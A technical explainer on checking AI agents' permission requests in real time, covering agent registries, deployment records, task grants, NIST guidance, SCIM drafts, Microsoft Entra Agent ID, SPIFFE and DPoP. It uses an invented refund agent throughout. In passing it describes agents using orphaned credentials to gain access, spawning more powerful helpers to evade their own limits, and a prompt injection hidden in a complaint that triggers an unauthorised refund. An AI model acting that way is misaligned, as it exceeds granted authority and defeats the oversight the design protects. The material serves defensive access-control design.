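# Checking AI agents' permission requests in real time: whether the agent should exist, is validly deployed and needs the access

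## What a check at every request has to establish

An AI agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools on behalf of a person or an organisation. Each time an agent tries to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading a file, sending a message or moving money, it makes a permission request, which some system has to allow, refuse or refer to a person. One run can produce hundreds of requests, and the facts that justified the agent's access at the start can change before the run ends. The agent's owner may retire it, an engineer may alter its tools, or a customer may drop the complaint it is handling. A real-time check therefore has to establish from current records, at each request, whether the agent should exist, whether the copy now running is an approved one, and whether its present task needs the permission.

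### From a goal to a tool call

People usually give an agent a goal and let it choose the steps. The harness, which is the program around the model, passes the goal to the model together with descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with either text or a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness passes the call on and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They note that an agent may repeat the loop several times, fetching data and tools for the model, before it returns an answer.

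The model can change things only through calls that another program executes, so a check can go between the call and its execution. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that one action can set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside services. The effects of a call may therefore occur some distance from where it leaves the harness.

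In an invented example, a retailer runs a refund agent, now at version 14. A support employee gives it case 881, in which a customer wants a refund for order 4471. The agent asks to read the order's payment record, then asks to refund 60 euros. These are two permission requests on two resources, and the agent could not have filled in the second until it had seen the result of the first.

People often confuse identification, authentication and authorisation. Identification names who is making the request, for example version 14 of the refund agent, acting for a particular employee. Authentication proves that the name is true, typically with a cryptographic key that only the named party holds. Authorisation is the decision about what the named party may do. Software often records the outcome in an access token, a short digital credential that specifies who may do what, for how long and at which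 service. The token's scope is the part that lists the permitted kinds of operation, such as "read payments" or "issue refunds".

Scopes tend to be coarse, so an agent's valid credential can permit more than the user approved. Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system issues a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service can correctly validate that credential and still deliver the summary to anyone. Similarly, a token with the scope "issue refunds" permits a refund of 6,000 euros on any order, even if the agent only needs to refund 60 euros on order 4471.

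*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives two principles that set the standard for these checks. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, even when a request looks like the last one. The paper also uses the word "principal" for the entity that receives authorisations and is ["thus the unit of accountability"](S11) in a computer system.

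### How the check moved towards the request

For decades, most companies checked people at the edge of the network and trusted whatever was inside. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) described how Google was replacing that arrangement with one in which access depended on an employee's credentials and the state of their device, regardless of network location. Google kept an inventory of every device it managed and issued a device a certificate only if its inventory entry was present and correct. The certificate was used to look up what Google knew about the device and did not grant access by itself.

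Their example is a code review application. An access control engine refused each request unless the user belonged to the engineering group and had a sufficient trust level, and the device was managed, in good standing and also sufficiently trusted. Checking each request against live records is therefore more than a decade old, and the device inventory is a clear precursor to the agent registry, the authoritative list of agents that are allowed to exist. None of the four conditions covers purpose, so an engineer who meets them can open the code for any reason. With employees, a company can rely on training, contracts and the fear of dismissal to make up for this.

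NIST turned this approach into general guidance in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). The publication defines zero trust around "least privilege per-request access decisions", which a policy decision point makes and a policy enforcement point carries out. It compares the older model to an airport where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area, and warns against treating one successful login as enough to approve every later request.

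Their detailed tenets are looser than the definition. Access to a resource is granted per session, and the trust evaluation behind it may have happened only "sometime recently". Policy determines what triggers a fresh check (elapsed time, a new resource, unusual activity), based on availability, usability and cost as well as security. An organisation could follow these tenets and still let one decision cover a hundred requests by an agent to the same database.

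Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observed that classic access control checks a request before granting access, and the access then persists. Their model, usage control (UCON), adds authorisation during use. The system tests the conditions continuously or at intervals and ends the use as soon as one fails. Their example was repeatedly checking whether a permission had been revoked before its expiry, and they said such checks were rarely implemented.

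UCON also allows for attributes that change because of the access itself, such as a prepaid balance that falls with each purchase. If the retailer caps the refund agent's daily payments, each refund reduces what remains. The check may therefore need to approve one request and refuse an identical one an hour later, even though nobody has changed the agent or its permissions.

### Why a check at login fits agents poorly

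In conventional software, programmers fix in advance which part calls which, but an agent works out its sequence of calls while running, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted analysis service, and at login nobody knows which it will do. Both routes produce the report, but the hosted one discloses the records to another party, and permission to read them does not include permission to share them.

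An outdated access decision can do more harm when it applies to an agent, because agents work faster than people. An employee who keeps access for an hour too long may open a few files, while an agent may open thousands. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that agents given broad access may try several routes to a goal and use unexpected tools or data. Even tightly limited agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. Fisher and Galluzzo expect human approval of each request to fail if organisations rely on it heavily, because people who receive a stream of prompts learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving.

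Delegation, in which a person, organisation or agent passes part of its authority to an agent, creates a different problem. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and it hands the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the user ends up with two items. No check on either purchasing agent alone would catch the excess. An agent's pending actions can also become outdated. If the recipient's details change or a manager withdraws approval while a message is queued, the message will still go out unless something checks again.

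These problems are not wholly new. Scheduled scripts also leave queued work, employees have always collected permissions they no longer need, and Fisher and Galluzzo present most of their list as decades-old failures of identity management. The case for checking more often is that agents make these problems worse and combine them. An agent can choose an unforeseen path, follow it at machine speed through several other agents, and finish before anyone looks. Login is still necessary because every later decision depends on knowing who is asking, but it cannot establish whether later requests should be allowed.

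### Existence, deployment and need

Whether an agent should exist depends on its continuing role in the organisation, including its purpose and its sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. The agent registry should record the answer.

*Is the agent's current deployment approved?* The check compares the copy running now with a deployment record, which describes the approved model, instructions, tools, configuration and environment, and gives an expiry date.

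*Does the task need the permission?* This question is about one operation on one resource for one task. The check compares the request with the task grant, which is the set of permissions that the organisation fixed before the task started and that the agent cannot widen by itself.

It is tempting to merge these, because in the ordinary run of things they all come out "yes" together. The refund agent shows how they come apart:

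- The retailer closed the agent's registry entry last week, after moving all refunds to another team. Nobody shut down the running copy. It still matches the deployment record for version 14 in every detail, and case 881 really does call for a look at order 4471. The request should fail, because the agent should no longer exist.
- The registry entry is active and the task is genuine, but a developer has added an e-mail tool to the running copy to test something. The name and version number are unchanged. What is running is no longer what the retailer approved, and payment data could now leave by a route that nobody reviewed.
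- The agent is registered and the copy is exactly the approved one. It asks for the payment record of order 4472, which belongs to a different customer. Nothing in case 881 requires it.

A valid token could accompany all three requests, partly because different people know whether an agent should exist, is validly deployed and needs the access, and these answers change at different rates. A business owner might review whether the agent should exist once a quarter, an engineering team changes the deployment with each release, and the need for access can change between one call and the next. A credential reflects only the answers at the time it was issued. Zhou and Zhang point out more generally that a valid credential does not establish that an action is still authorised, since someone may have revoked the grant, or another agent may already have used up the amount it allowed.

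### Four moments at which to check

In the invented case, the employee signs in at 9:00, and at 9:05 the agent receives a token that lasts an hour. The agent calls the refund tool at 9:40, and the payment service sends out the day's refunds together at 18:00.

A login check at 9:00 can establish who the employee is and perhaps which agent the employee has opened. It cannot establish anything about order 4471, because that order has not come up yet.

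When the system issues the token, it can check all three questions for the access described in the token's scope. The result then stands until the token expires at 10:05. If the security team withdraws approval for version 14 at 9:20, the token still works for another 45 minutes unless the receiving service checks for revocations. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay but don't eliminate it.

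A check on the call itself, at 9:40, detects the withdrawal if it uses a current record. This is also the earliest point at which the order number and amount are available, because the model had not generated them before. The system cannot check whether the agent needs the access any earlier, because it must compare a specific operation with the task grant.

That leaves more than eight hours before any money moves. At 15:00 a colleague refunds the same order by hand. Only a check at the moment of effect, just before the payment service pays out, will show that the 60 euros are no longer due. Such a check works only if the service that performs the operation cooperates. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. They add that a call may time out, leaving the agent unable to tell whether it succeeded. A retry might then pay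 twice, unless both attempts carry the same identifier and the service recognises it.

Reading the payment record is different because the disclosure happens almost at the same time as the call and is complete once the data reach the agent. Revocation can stop the next read but cannot undo that one, so the check on the call is the last chance to prevent it. A designer therefore has to work out when each operation takes effect and place the final check accordingly. Checking everything at the last possible moment also has drawbacks, because each check takes time and depends on records that somebody must keep current. Many outside services also offer no way to re-examine a request once they have accepted it.

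### What NIST asked, and where its project stands

There is no settled official design for these checks yet. The most direct public attempt to develop one began in February 2026, when NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues and invited comments until 2 April. Much of the paper is a list of questions. On identification, they asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. On authentication, they asked what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

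Their questions on authorisation come closest to asking whether an agent needs the access it requests. They asked how an organisation can establish least privilege when it cannot fully predict the agent's actions at deployment, and whether policy can change with the agent's context. If an agent gains new tools and combines data from several sources, they asked how sensitive the combined data is and whether the user may see it. They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and convey the intent behind it, and how to handle delegation from a person. Other questions covered tamper-proof logs and prompt injection, in which text planted in an agent's instructions or in material it reads steers its behaviour.

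Whether an agent should exist gets the least attention. None of the questions covers how an organisation decides this; the closest item is a candidate standard for creating, updating and removing identities across systems. The proposed scope is also limited to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has some control over both the agent and the systems it reaches. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

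The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post by Fisher and Galluzzo, which draws on the comments and on other talks with people in the field, concentrates on shared passwords, long-lived keys, overly broad access, agents that run under a user's own account, and too much reliance on human approval. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, from a separate NIST exercise on agent security, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

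The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments on its concept paper through an online resource hub, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". It lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", and the centre now takes feedback on a rolling basis as it releases material. In November, the centre was still planning the demonstration, which would show identification, authentication and authorisation working together on commercially available products.

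## Recording which agents should exist

A check can refuse a retired agent only if somebody has recorded the retirement. The agent registry holds that record and lists the agents approved by someone with the authority to decide. It is easy to confuse with an inventory, which lists the agents an organisation has found running, whether or not anyone approved them. If a checker treats a complete inventory as a registry, it will let every agent through, because any agent that can make a request is running.

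### What an entry needs to contain

*AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for agent records. Companies already use the SCIM protocol to copy staff records from a central directory into the services their staff use, and to update or remove those records later. Under the proposal, the retailer from the earlier example could create a record for its refund agent at the payment service and later mark it inactive.

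The proposed record requires only a display name, a unique name and a true-or-false field called "active", and each service decides what "active" means. A description and a list of owners are optional, and the sample record has no owner. A checker could use this record to refuse an agent that someone has switched off, but not to find out whether the agent's owner has left or its project has ended.

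A fuller entry for the refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a checker can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | refund-agent | A caller that matches no entry |
| Sponsor | Head of customer service | An agent for which no current employee is accountable |
| Purpose | Refund customers for faulty or missing orders | Nothing automatically; reviewers use it |
| Permitted kinds of task | Refund cases | A task of another kind, such as screening job applicants |
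| Status | Active | Any request from a suspended or retired agent |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | An agent whose sponsor has not confirmed in time that it is still needed |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 | Any request after that date, even if everyone has forgotten the agent |

Software cannot reliably apply a purpose written in free text, so the record also expresses it as permitted kinds of task, which a program can compare. These categories should be broad. *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) adds a validity period and a fuller set of statuses to the record that Wahl and colleagues propose, but deliberately leaves out lists of what an agent may do with each tool. Kushwaha treats those lists as authorisation policy and argues that lists of forbidden actions give false assurance because they are incomplete. On this view, "refund cases" belongs in the registry, while permission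 to refund 60 euros on order 4471 belongs in the task grant.

The format also allows one agent to own another, so a checker may have to follow the chain of owners until it reaches a person or a group. Kushwaha adds that an agent should not normally be able to create a helper with more authority than its own, because it could then use the helper to get around its own limits.

Both documents are individual drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Neither is an agreed standard, and such drafts often lapse. An earlier draft, *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), expired in April 2026.

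### Kinds of agent and running copies

On a busy day the retailer might run 3,000 copies of the refund agent, each for a few minutes. Nobody can approve them one by one, so the retailer has to approve the kind of agent and apply that approval to each copy.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives agents their own accounts in a company's Microsoft directory and has a record for each of these levels. An agent identity blueprint describes a kind of agent, and an agent identity is the account of one agent of that kind. Microsoft gives the example of a sales assistant with a single blueprint and a separate identity for each of several teams, such as the North American and South American teams. An administrator can disable one team's assistant or all of them.

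One agent identity usually covers many running copies of the agent. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends that replicas of the same code share one identity, because separate identities would add records without improving audit or access control. It considers a separate identity for each meeting or document impractical at high volume, and suggests that the application use session identifiers to tell these interactions apart.

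The refund agent therefore has one registry entry and 3,000 session identifiers. When the harness starts a copy, it should log the copy's session identifier, registry entry, case number and start time. The checker looks up the registry entry, so suspending that entry stops every copy. To stop only one copy, the retailer needs a separate list of blocked sessions, because individual copies have no registry entries of their own.

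Microsoft also supports temporary identities, which a coordinating agent creates for one session and deletes afterwards. This gives each session its own record, but creating the identity takes an unpredictable amount of time. According to Microsoft, a program that creates identities using its own permissions rather than a user's can have at most 250 under one blueprint. Deleted identities count towards this limit until they are permanently deleted, by default after 30 days. At one identity per session, that allows about eight sessions a day unless someone purges the deleted identities sooner.

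### From request to retirement

If a customer service manager wants the refund agent, the request should name a sponsor, a purpose, the kinds of task the agent will do and an end date. Someone other than the manager should decide whether to approve it. The approver can ask whether an existing agent already does the work and whether the proposed sponsor has accepted the role.

In Kushwaha's scheme, a new record normally starts as "established", meaning that the agent has an entry but cannot yet authenticate. It becomes "active" once it passes the organisation's checks. Microsoft similarly recommends that an identity administrator confirm an agent's sponsor, permissions and applicable policies before the agent goes into production.

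When an agent's sponsor changes, the new sponsor needs to accept the role as well as be named in the sponsor field. The retailer could give them two weeks to confirm that the agent is still needed, and suspend it if they don't answer. This will sometimes interrupt useful work, so agents that keep important services running need a second sponsor who can answer.

Kushwaha distinguishes two ways of stopping an agent temporarily. "Suspended" is an ordinary administrative pause, while "quarantined" is for security investigations. The service must immediately block all access for a quarantined agent, because a compromised agent can keep acting at machine speed while administrators work out what to do. It must also freeze the agent's record so that investigators can see its owners, credentials and connections as they were. A quarantined agent normally goes back to "suspended" before anyone can reactivate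 it.

The last status, "archived", is permanent. The identity standard ISO/IEC 24760-1 allows organisations to restore archived identities, but Kushwaha rejects this for agents because it could quietly return authority that someone had withdrawn for good reason. If the organisation needs the agent's work again, it should create a new entry and keep the old one for audit. An agent retired by mistake then needs a new approval and new credentials, which seems worthwhile to prevent old agents from returning without review.

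A change in an agent's status also has to apply to the access it already holds. Under the draft, services must revoke existing tokens and sessions when an agent becomes quarantined or archived. The draft only recommends this for a suspended agent, so an organisation that wants suspension to take effect immediately has to require revocation itself.

### The lookup at request time

The checker uses the caller's identifier, which it must already have authenticated, to look up the matching entry in the registry. It then reads the entry's status, compares the current time with its dates and confirms that the task is of a permitted kind. The lookup has four possible results.

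An "active" status only allows the request to go on to the checks on deployment and need. A "suspended" or "expired" status leads to a refusal. Retrying won't help a suspended agent, so the harness should end the task and notify the sponsor. If the status is "expired", the sponsor needs to review the agent. "Unknown" can mean that nobody registered the agent, somebody deleted its entry or the checker queried the wrong registry. The checker should refuse the request in all three cases and report the caller, because an unregistered agent may have other routes to the same data. If the registry doesn't respond, the checker should not record the agent as unknown, because a failed lookup doesn't show whether the agent is registered.

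In Kushwaha's scheme, an agent's stored status does not change when its validity period ends. An agent whose validity ended on 30 June still has the status "active" on 1 July. The true-or-false field that Wahl and colleagues define must match that status, so it is still true, and a program that reads only that field will pass an expired agent. Kushwaha expects services to check the validity dates whenever an agent authenticates or requests a token, and to treat an agent outside its period as suspended. Even if a service follows the draft, a token issued on the last day can outlast the expiry date, so the checker should check the dates again at each request.

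### Microsoft Entra Agent ID in practice

Entra Agent ID is now generally available, and it makes each agent's ability to authenticate depend on the agent's record. An agent identity has no credentials of its own, so when an agent needs a token, its software uses the blueprint's credentials to request one for that identity. Microsoft also limits what a blueprint can do in the directory itself to creating and removing agent identities.

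A single switch can therefore stop every agent of a kind, but an attacker with a stolen credential can also compromise them all. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026), an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can access all of its agent identities, including those in other organisations' directories. For this reason, Microsoft advises using separate blueprints for agents that do not already share a runtime, secrets and a network.

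Microsoft distinguishes an agent's owners, who manage its settings and credentials, from its sponsors, who are accountable for its purpose and decide whether the organisation still needs it. Anyone creating a blueprint or an agent identity must name a sponsor, but owners are optional. If a user creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, that user becomes the sponsor, unless they are an agent administrator. This default fills the sponsor field, but the user who created the agent may be the only person who ever judged it necessary.

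Sponsors can disable or delete their agents but cannot change technical settings. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether sponsors can re-enable a disabled agent, so an organisation that depends on the answer should test it.

When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers the sponsorship to that person's manager. Administrators can add automated workflows that e-mail the manager and any co-sponsors. Microsoft warns that without these workflows the transfer happens without notice, and the agent keeps its permissions while nobody knows they are now responsible for it. A search for empty sponsor fields will not find such agents, because the field names a current employee. Groups can also be sponsors, which avoids depending on one person, but changes in an automatically maintained group can take up to 24 hours to take effect for sponsorship, according to Microsoft's *Add and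 manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*.

An administrator can disable one agent identity, a whole blueprint, or all agent identities in the organisation. The organisation-wide block uses Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in policies. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* states that this prevents agents from authenticating and receiving tokens. It does not guarantee that tokens already issued will stop working, so a service that needs an immediate stop should look up the agent's status itself. Microsoft also warns that disabling agent identities may make Microsoft products fail and push teams to build agents on ordinary application accounts, where they are harder to see. Using the organisation-wide block freely could therefore leave a company with a less complete registry.

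When an administrator deletes a blueprint in Entra, a background task deletes its agent identities, possibly hours or days later. An administrator can restore the deleted objects for 30 days, after which Entra removes them permanently. A company that wants a lasting record of its retired agents has to export one before then. Kushwaha instead proposes archiving entries, which can never become active again but should remain readable.

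Entra lists only agents that have Entra identities. Microsoft has moved the full inventory, which also includes agents without them, to a separate product called Agent 365. According to Microsoft's customer notice *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), agents registered only through the old interface would stop functioning unless customers registered them again before 15 June. An agent that its sponsor still needed could therefore be wrongly denied access because a customer missed the deadline.

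### Company registries and schemes that span organisations

A company's registry lists only its own agents, so the company can't use it to check a supplier's agent. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, give the example of a payment agent told to send $50,000 to another agent that appears to handle a supplier's invoices. The second agent has a valid web certificate, but that proves only that somebody controls the web address, and a fraudster can register a similar address and get a certificate for it.

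The Agent Name Service ties each agent to an internet domain name. A registration authority confirms that the applicant controls the domain, then issues a certificate for one version of the agent, with a name such as ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com. It also enters the registration in an append-only log, where anyone can look up the agent's status and history without an account. Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration. The domain registrar GoDaddy already runs such a registry.

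An ANS registration proves less than an entry in a company registry. It requires only a domain, a version, an address for reaching the agent and a certificate request. Courtney and colleagues state that the authority does not assess whether an agent is well governed or well behaved. The log can therefore show that the holder of a domain declared version 1.0.0, but not that anyone at the company decided the agent was necessary. When a new version is registered, the old one stays active until its operator revokes it, and the scheme sets no deadline for this.

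A second scheme, from Project NANDA, splits each agent's record into a short index entry and a larger signed document. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide index with entries of at most 120 bytes, although its sample entry is about twice that long even without its signature. Each entry points to the larger document, called AgentFacts, which contains the agent's capabilities, network addresses and certificates. Operators can update this document often without changing the index. Issuers sign the claims in it, and clients can check a status list to see whether an issuer has withdrawn a claim.

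Raskar and colleagues aim for revocation in under a second, but the actual delay depends on how often the client checks. The sample index entry lets clients keep their copy for an hour. Once two agents have made contact, they don't need the index again until their session expires. This is sensible for finding agents, but a service that checks an agent's status at each request must also consult the status list each time.

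For a company, the main attraction of such schemes is filtering. Wang, Raskar and colleagues (2025), in *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice*, describe records with signed certifications and reputation scores, which a company could use to exclude outside agents that do not meet its rules. *TessIndex* (2026), which proposes a competing system, argues that NANDA does not fully define how to bind an agent to its owner and that ANS is closer to a directory than to a full identity record. This criticism may be self-interested, but it matters here because without a reliable record of the owner, a checker cannot find out who is accountable for the agent.

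A company is well placed to keep a central registry of its agents because it knows why it built each one, who is responsible for it and when its work ends. It can also switch an agent off, and it doesn't have to tell competitors which agents it runs. A cross-organisation scheme is useful when neither side can see the other's records, but it can show little more than who is responsible for an agent and whether they have withdrawn it. Outsiders cannot judge, for example, whether a retailer still needs its refund agent.

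A company registry and a public listing can work together. In NANDA's design, the worldwide index can hold just a pointer to a company's registry, which then controls how much is disclosed. A company can also run ANS entirely inside its own network. NIST's project covers agents inside an enterprise. For those agents, the company registry should come first, because a public listing can only record a decision the company has already made.

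### How registries fail

Agents often go unregistered without anyone meaning to hide them. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, could create them as ordinary application accounts, and developers still tend to register new agents as applications out of habit. These accounts have no sponsor and no agent-specific log entries. An agent that runs under an employee's account is even harder to find, because the logs show only the employee. One possible sign is a sustained run of varied requests made faster than a person could manage.

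An agent whose sponsor has left is easy to find if the sponsor field points to a closed account. If the sponsorship was silently transferred to someone else, a better test is when the current sponsor last confirmed the agent. Microsoft's best-practice guide recommends that sponsors confirm their agents every 6 to 12 months, with a quarterly search for agents that have no sponsor or no recent activity. On a yearly schedule, an agent that is no longer needed the day after a review can remain active for almost a year. Agents that can move money or read sensitive records therefore need shorter review intervals or an expiry date tied to the project.

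Even one successful request from an agent after its retirement date means that the agent still had a live credential and that some service did not apply the retirement. The organisation then needs to find out which credential the agent used, because other agents may share it.

When many copies of an agent share one entry, legitimate replicas look the same in the registry as a copy that a developer started on a laptop, so the check on each deployment has to establish which copies are genuine. Signs of such a laptop copy are sessions from an unexpected environment, or more simultaneous sessions than the harness has started.

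Approving every agent is the hardest registry failure to spot from a single entry, because each entry looks complete. The signs appear when entries are compared: approvals within seconds of the request, the same purpose pasted into dozens of records, and reviews in which sponsors renew entries in one batch. A low rejection rate is weaker evidence, because teams may drop poor proposals before submitting them. Stronger evidence is that no review has ever led to an agent being retired, particularly if the company has closed projects and reorganised teams during that time.

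### Comparing the registry with observed traffic

An organisation can find these failures by comparing the registry with the callers in its logs. Suppose the retailer has 40 active entries, and its logs show 43 distinct callers over 30 days that appear to be agents. Of these callers, 36 match active entries, two match retired entries and five match no entry. The other four active entries had no traffic.

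The two retired callers are urgent because they show that a shutdown failed. The five unknown callers need an owner before anyone can decide what to do with them, and blocking them immediately might stop a process the business depends on. The four silent agents may be obsolete, but one might run only at the end of the financial year, so the sponsor should decide. The retailer should also search for entries that are past their expiry date but are still marked "active", a query that Kushwaha's draft explicitly supports.

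The result depends on how the retailer identified the 43 callers. Entra's sign-in logs have a filter for agents, but it recognises them by account type, so it misses any agent that a developer registered as an ordinary application. The search is meant to find such agents, so the retailer also has to check, for example, which application accounts send requests to AI model providers, or which accounts call an unusually wide range of tools. Both checks will also pick up ordinary software, so someone has to examine the matches.

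Recording agents that run on other companies' platforms requires another source of data. Microsoft has been developing a feature that syncs agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI into the Agent 365 registry, and scheduled its general release for July 2026 in its roadmap. An imported agent should get a status such as "awaiting approval" and go through the same review as a new request. If the import marks it as active, the next lookup will treat it as approved merely because it was already running.

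## Establishing which agent is asking and for whom

The checker uses the identifier in a request to look up the agent in the registry. Any program can send the identifier "refund-agent", so the checker needs evidence that the request comes from that agent. It must also identify the person the agent is working for, because an agent working for a support employee should not be able to do anything that employee is not allowed to do.

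### Credentials that work for whoever holds them

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it an employee's password or an API key, a fixed string that the service accepts from any caller. Fisher and Galluzzo describe both practices as common in their August post for NIST. To the service, an agent using an employee's password looks exactly like the employee. An API key usually gives access to the whole service and doesn't prove who is calling. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where other programs, including other agents, can find them.

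Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. A token's scope and expiry date limit the damage from theft, but a stolen copy works as well as the original until it expires.

Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes how these weaknesses combine in current deployments. Agents identify themselves with a fixed name and secret, and the tokens they get contain nothing about the user. Tools later in the chain sometimes share one API token with broad access. If the retailer had set up its refund agent this way, the payment service's log for order 4471 might show only the shared token, not which agent had asked for the refund or for which employee.

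### How SPIRE identifies a running process

With a password or key, somebody has to give the program a secret before it can prove anything, and that secret can leak. SPIFFE, a set of open standards for identifying software, avoids this by relying on evidence from the machine and operating system. SPIRE is software that implements these standards. It installs a helper program on each machine, which its documentation confusingly calls an "agent". For the refund agent, the procedure in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* would run like this:

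1. An administrator adds an entry to the SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name, such as spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent, with the properties a process must have to receive that name, such as a particular system account.
2. The helper program starts and proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it sends the server an identity document that Amazon issued for the machine, and the server asks Amazon to confirm it. On other hardware, a key in a security chip can do the same job. The server then gives the helper an identity of its own.
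3. The server sends the helper only the entries that apply to its machine. The helper obtains signed identity documents for them and keeps these ready.
4. The refund agent's harness asks the helper for an identity, without supplying a name or a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up properties such as its user account, its file path or its place in the company's container system.
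5. The helper compares these properties with the entries. If they match, it gives the harness the identity document, typically a certificate with a private key.

The harness can now use the key to prove its identity to the payment service. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the agent, but only until the certificate expires. According to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, certificates last an hour by default, and SPIRE delivers replacements automatically.

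SPIRE identifies processes, which don't always correspond to individual agents. If one harness process runs both the refund agent and a complaints agent, SPIRE cannot tell them apart, so the harness must distinguish them. The process also receives the same identity if a developer rewrites the refund agent's instructions without changing its system account, so the deployment needs a separate check.

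SPIRE's entries are also separate from the agent registry, so when the retailer retires the refund agent in the registry, SPIRE will keep issuing certificates to any leftover copy until someone removes the SPIRE entry too. Using the SPIFFE name as the agent's identifier in the registry is a sensible precaution, because the checker can then find the agent's retired status even when its certificate is valid.

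### Tying a token to its sender

SPIRE gives the harness an identity, but many services also expect an access token issued under the OAuth 2.0 standard. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines a way to make a stolen token useless on its own.

The harness creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it asks the authorization server (the service that issues tokens) for access, it signs a proof with that key, and the server ties the new token to the matching public key. The harness must then send a fresh proof with every request. The payment service checks that the same private key signed the proof, so somebody who copies the token from a log cannot use it.

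The proof covers less of the request than one might expect:

| Part of the request | Refund example | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST | Yes |
| Address | payments.retailer.example/refunds | Yes |
| Access token | The employee's delegated token | Yes, through a hash |
| Time and unique number | 9:40, plus a random value | Yes |
| Query string | ?order=4471 | No |
| Headers | Language, content type | No |
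| Body, including tool arguments | Order 4471, 60 euros | No |

The proof does not cover the body of the request, so a proof for a refund of 60 euros would also fit a refund of 6,000 euros at the same address. Encryption normally stops anyone from changing the request in transit, but a gateway that decrypts the traffic could change the amount without invalidating the proof. Fett and colleagues left the body out deliberately to keep the scheme simple, and they allow designers to add other signed fields. The proof does cover the main part of the address, so for reads the retailer could put the order number there, as in /payments/4471.

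Because of this gap, Silverlock recommends in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, that the harness finalise the complete request, including its arguments and recipient, before asking for authorisation, and then execute that same request. If the harness checks one version and sends another, DPoP will not reveal the difference.

DPoP also offers little protection against an attacker who can run code inside the harness, because that attacker can have new proofs signed. Prompt injection requires less access. Suppose a customer's complaint contains hidden text that leads the model to request a refund on order 4472. The model never sees the private key, but the harness signs the model's calls, so the request arrives with a valid proof. Fett and colleagues warn that a valid proof alone is not enough to decide on access.

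Someone with temporary control of a client can also prepare proofs dated in the future and use them elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs at work and takes them to another computer to avoid the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service issued recently.

### Recording the agent and the person

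None of this establishes whom the agent is working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another and distinguishes two ways of acting for somebody. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the receiving service cannot tell the agent from that user. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent.

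For case 881, the harness would send the authorization server a token for the employee and another for the refund agent. The main contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.retailer.example",
  "sub": "employee-27@retailer.example",
  "scope": "payments.read refunds.issue",
  "exp": 1796205900,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash-of-the-harness-public-key" },
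  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent" }
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the employee, and "act" identifies the agent acting for them. The "iss" field names the issuer, "aud" names the only service that should accept the token, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The "cnf" field ties the token to the harness's DPoP key. The payment service can now look up the agent in the registry, check the employee's own rights, and log both names.

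The authorization server can leave out "act", so anyone building this should decode a real token to check that the field is there. The employee's original token can also contain a "may_act" field, which lists who may act for that employee. The server can use this field to refuse an agent that has the employee's token but isn't listed.

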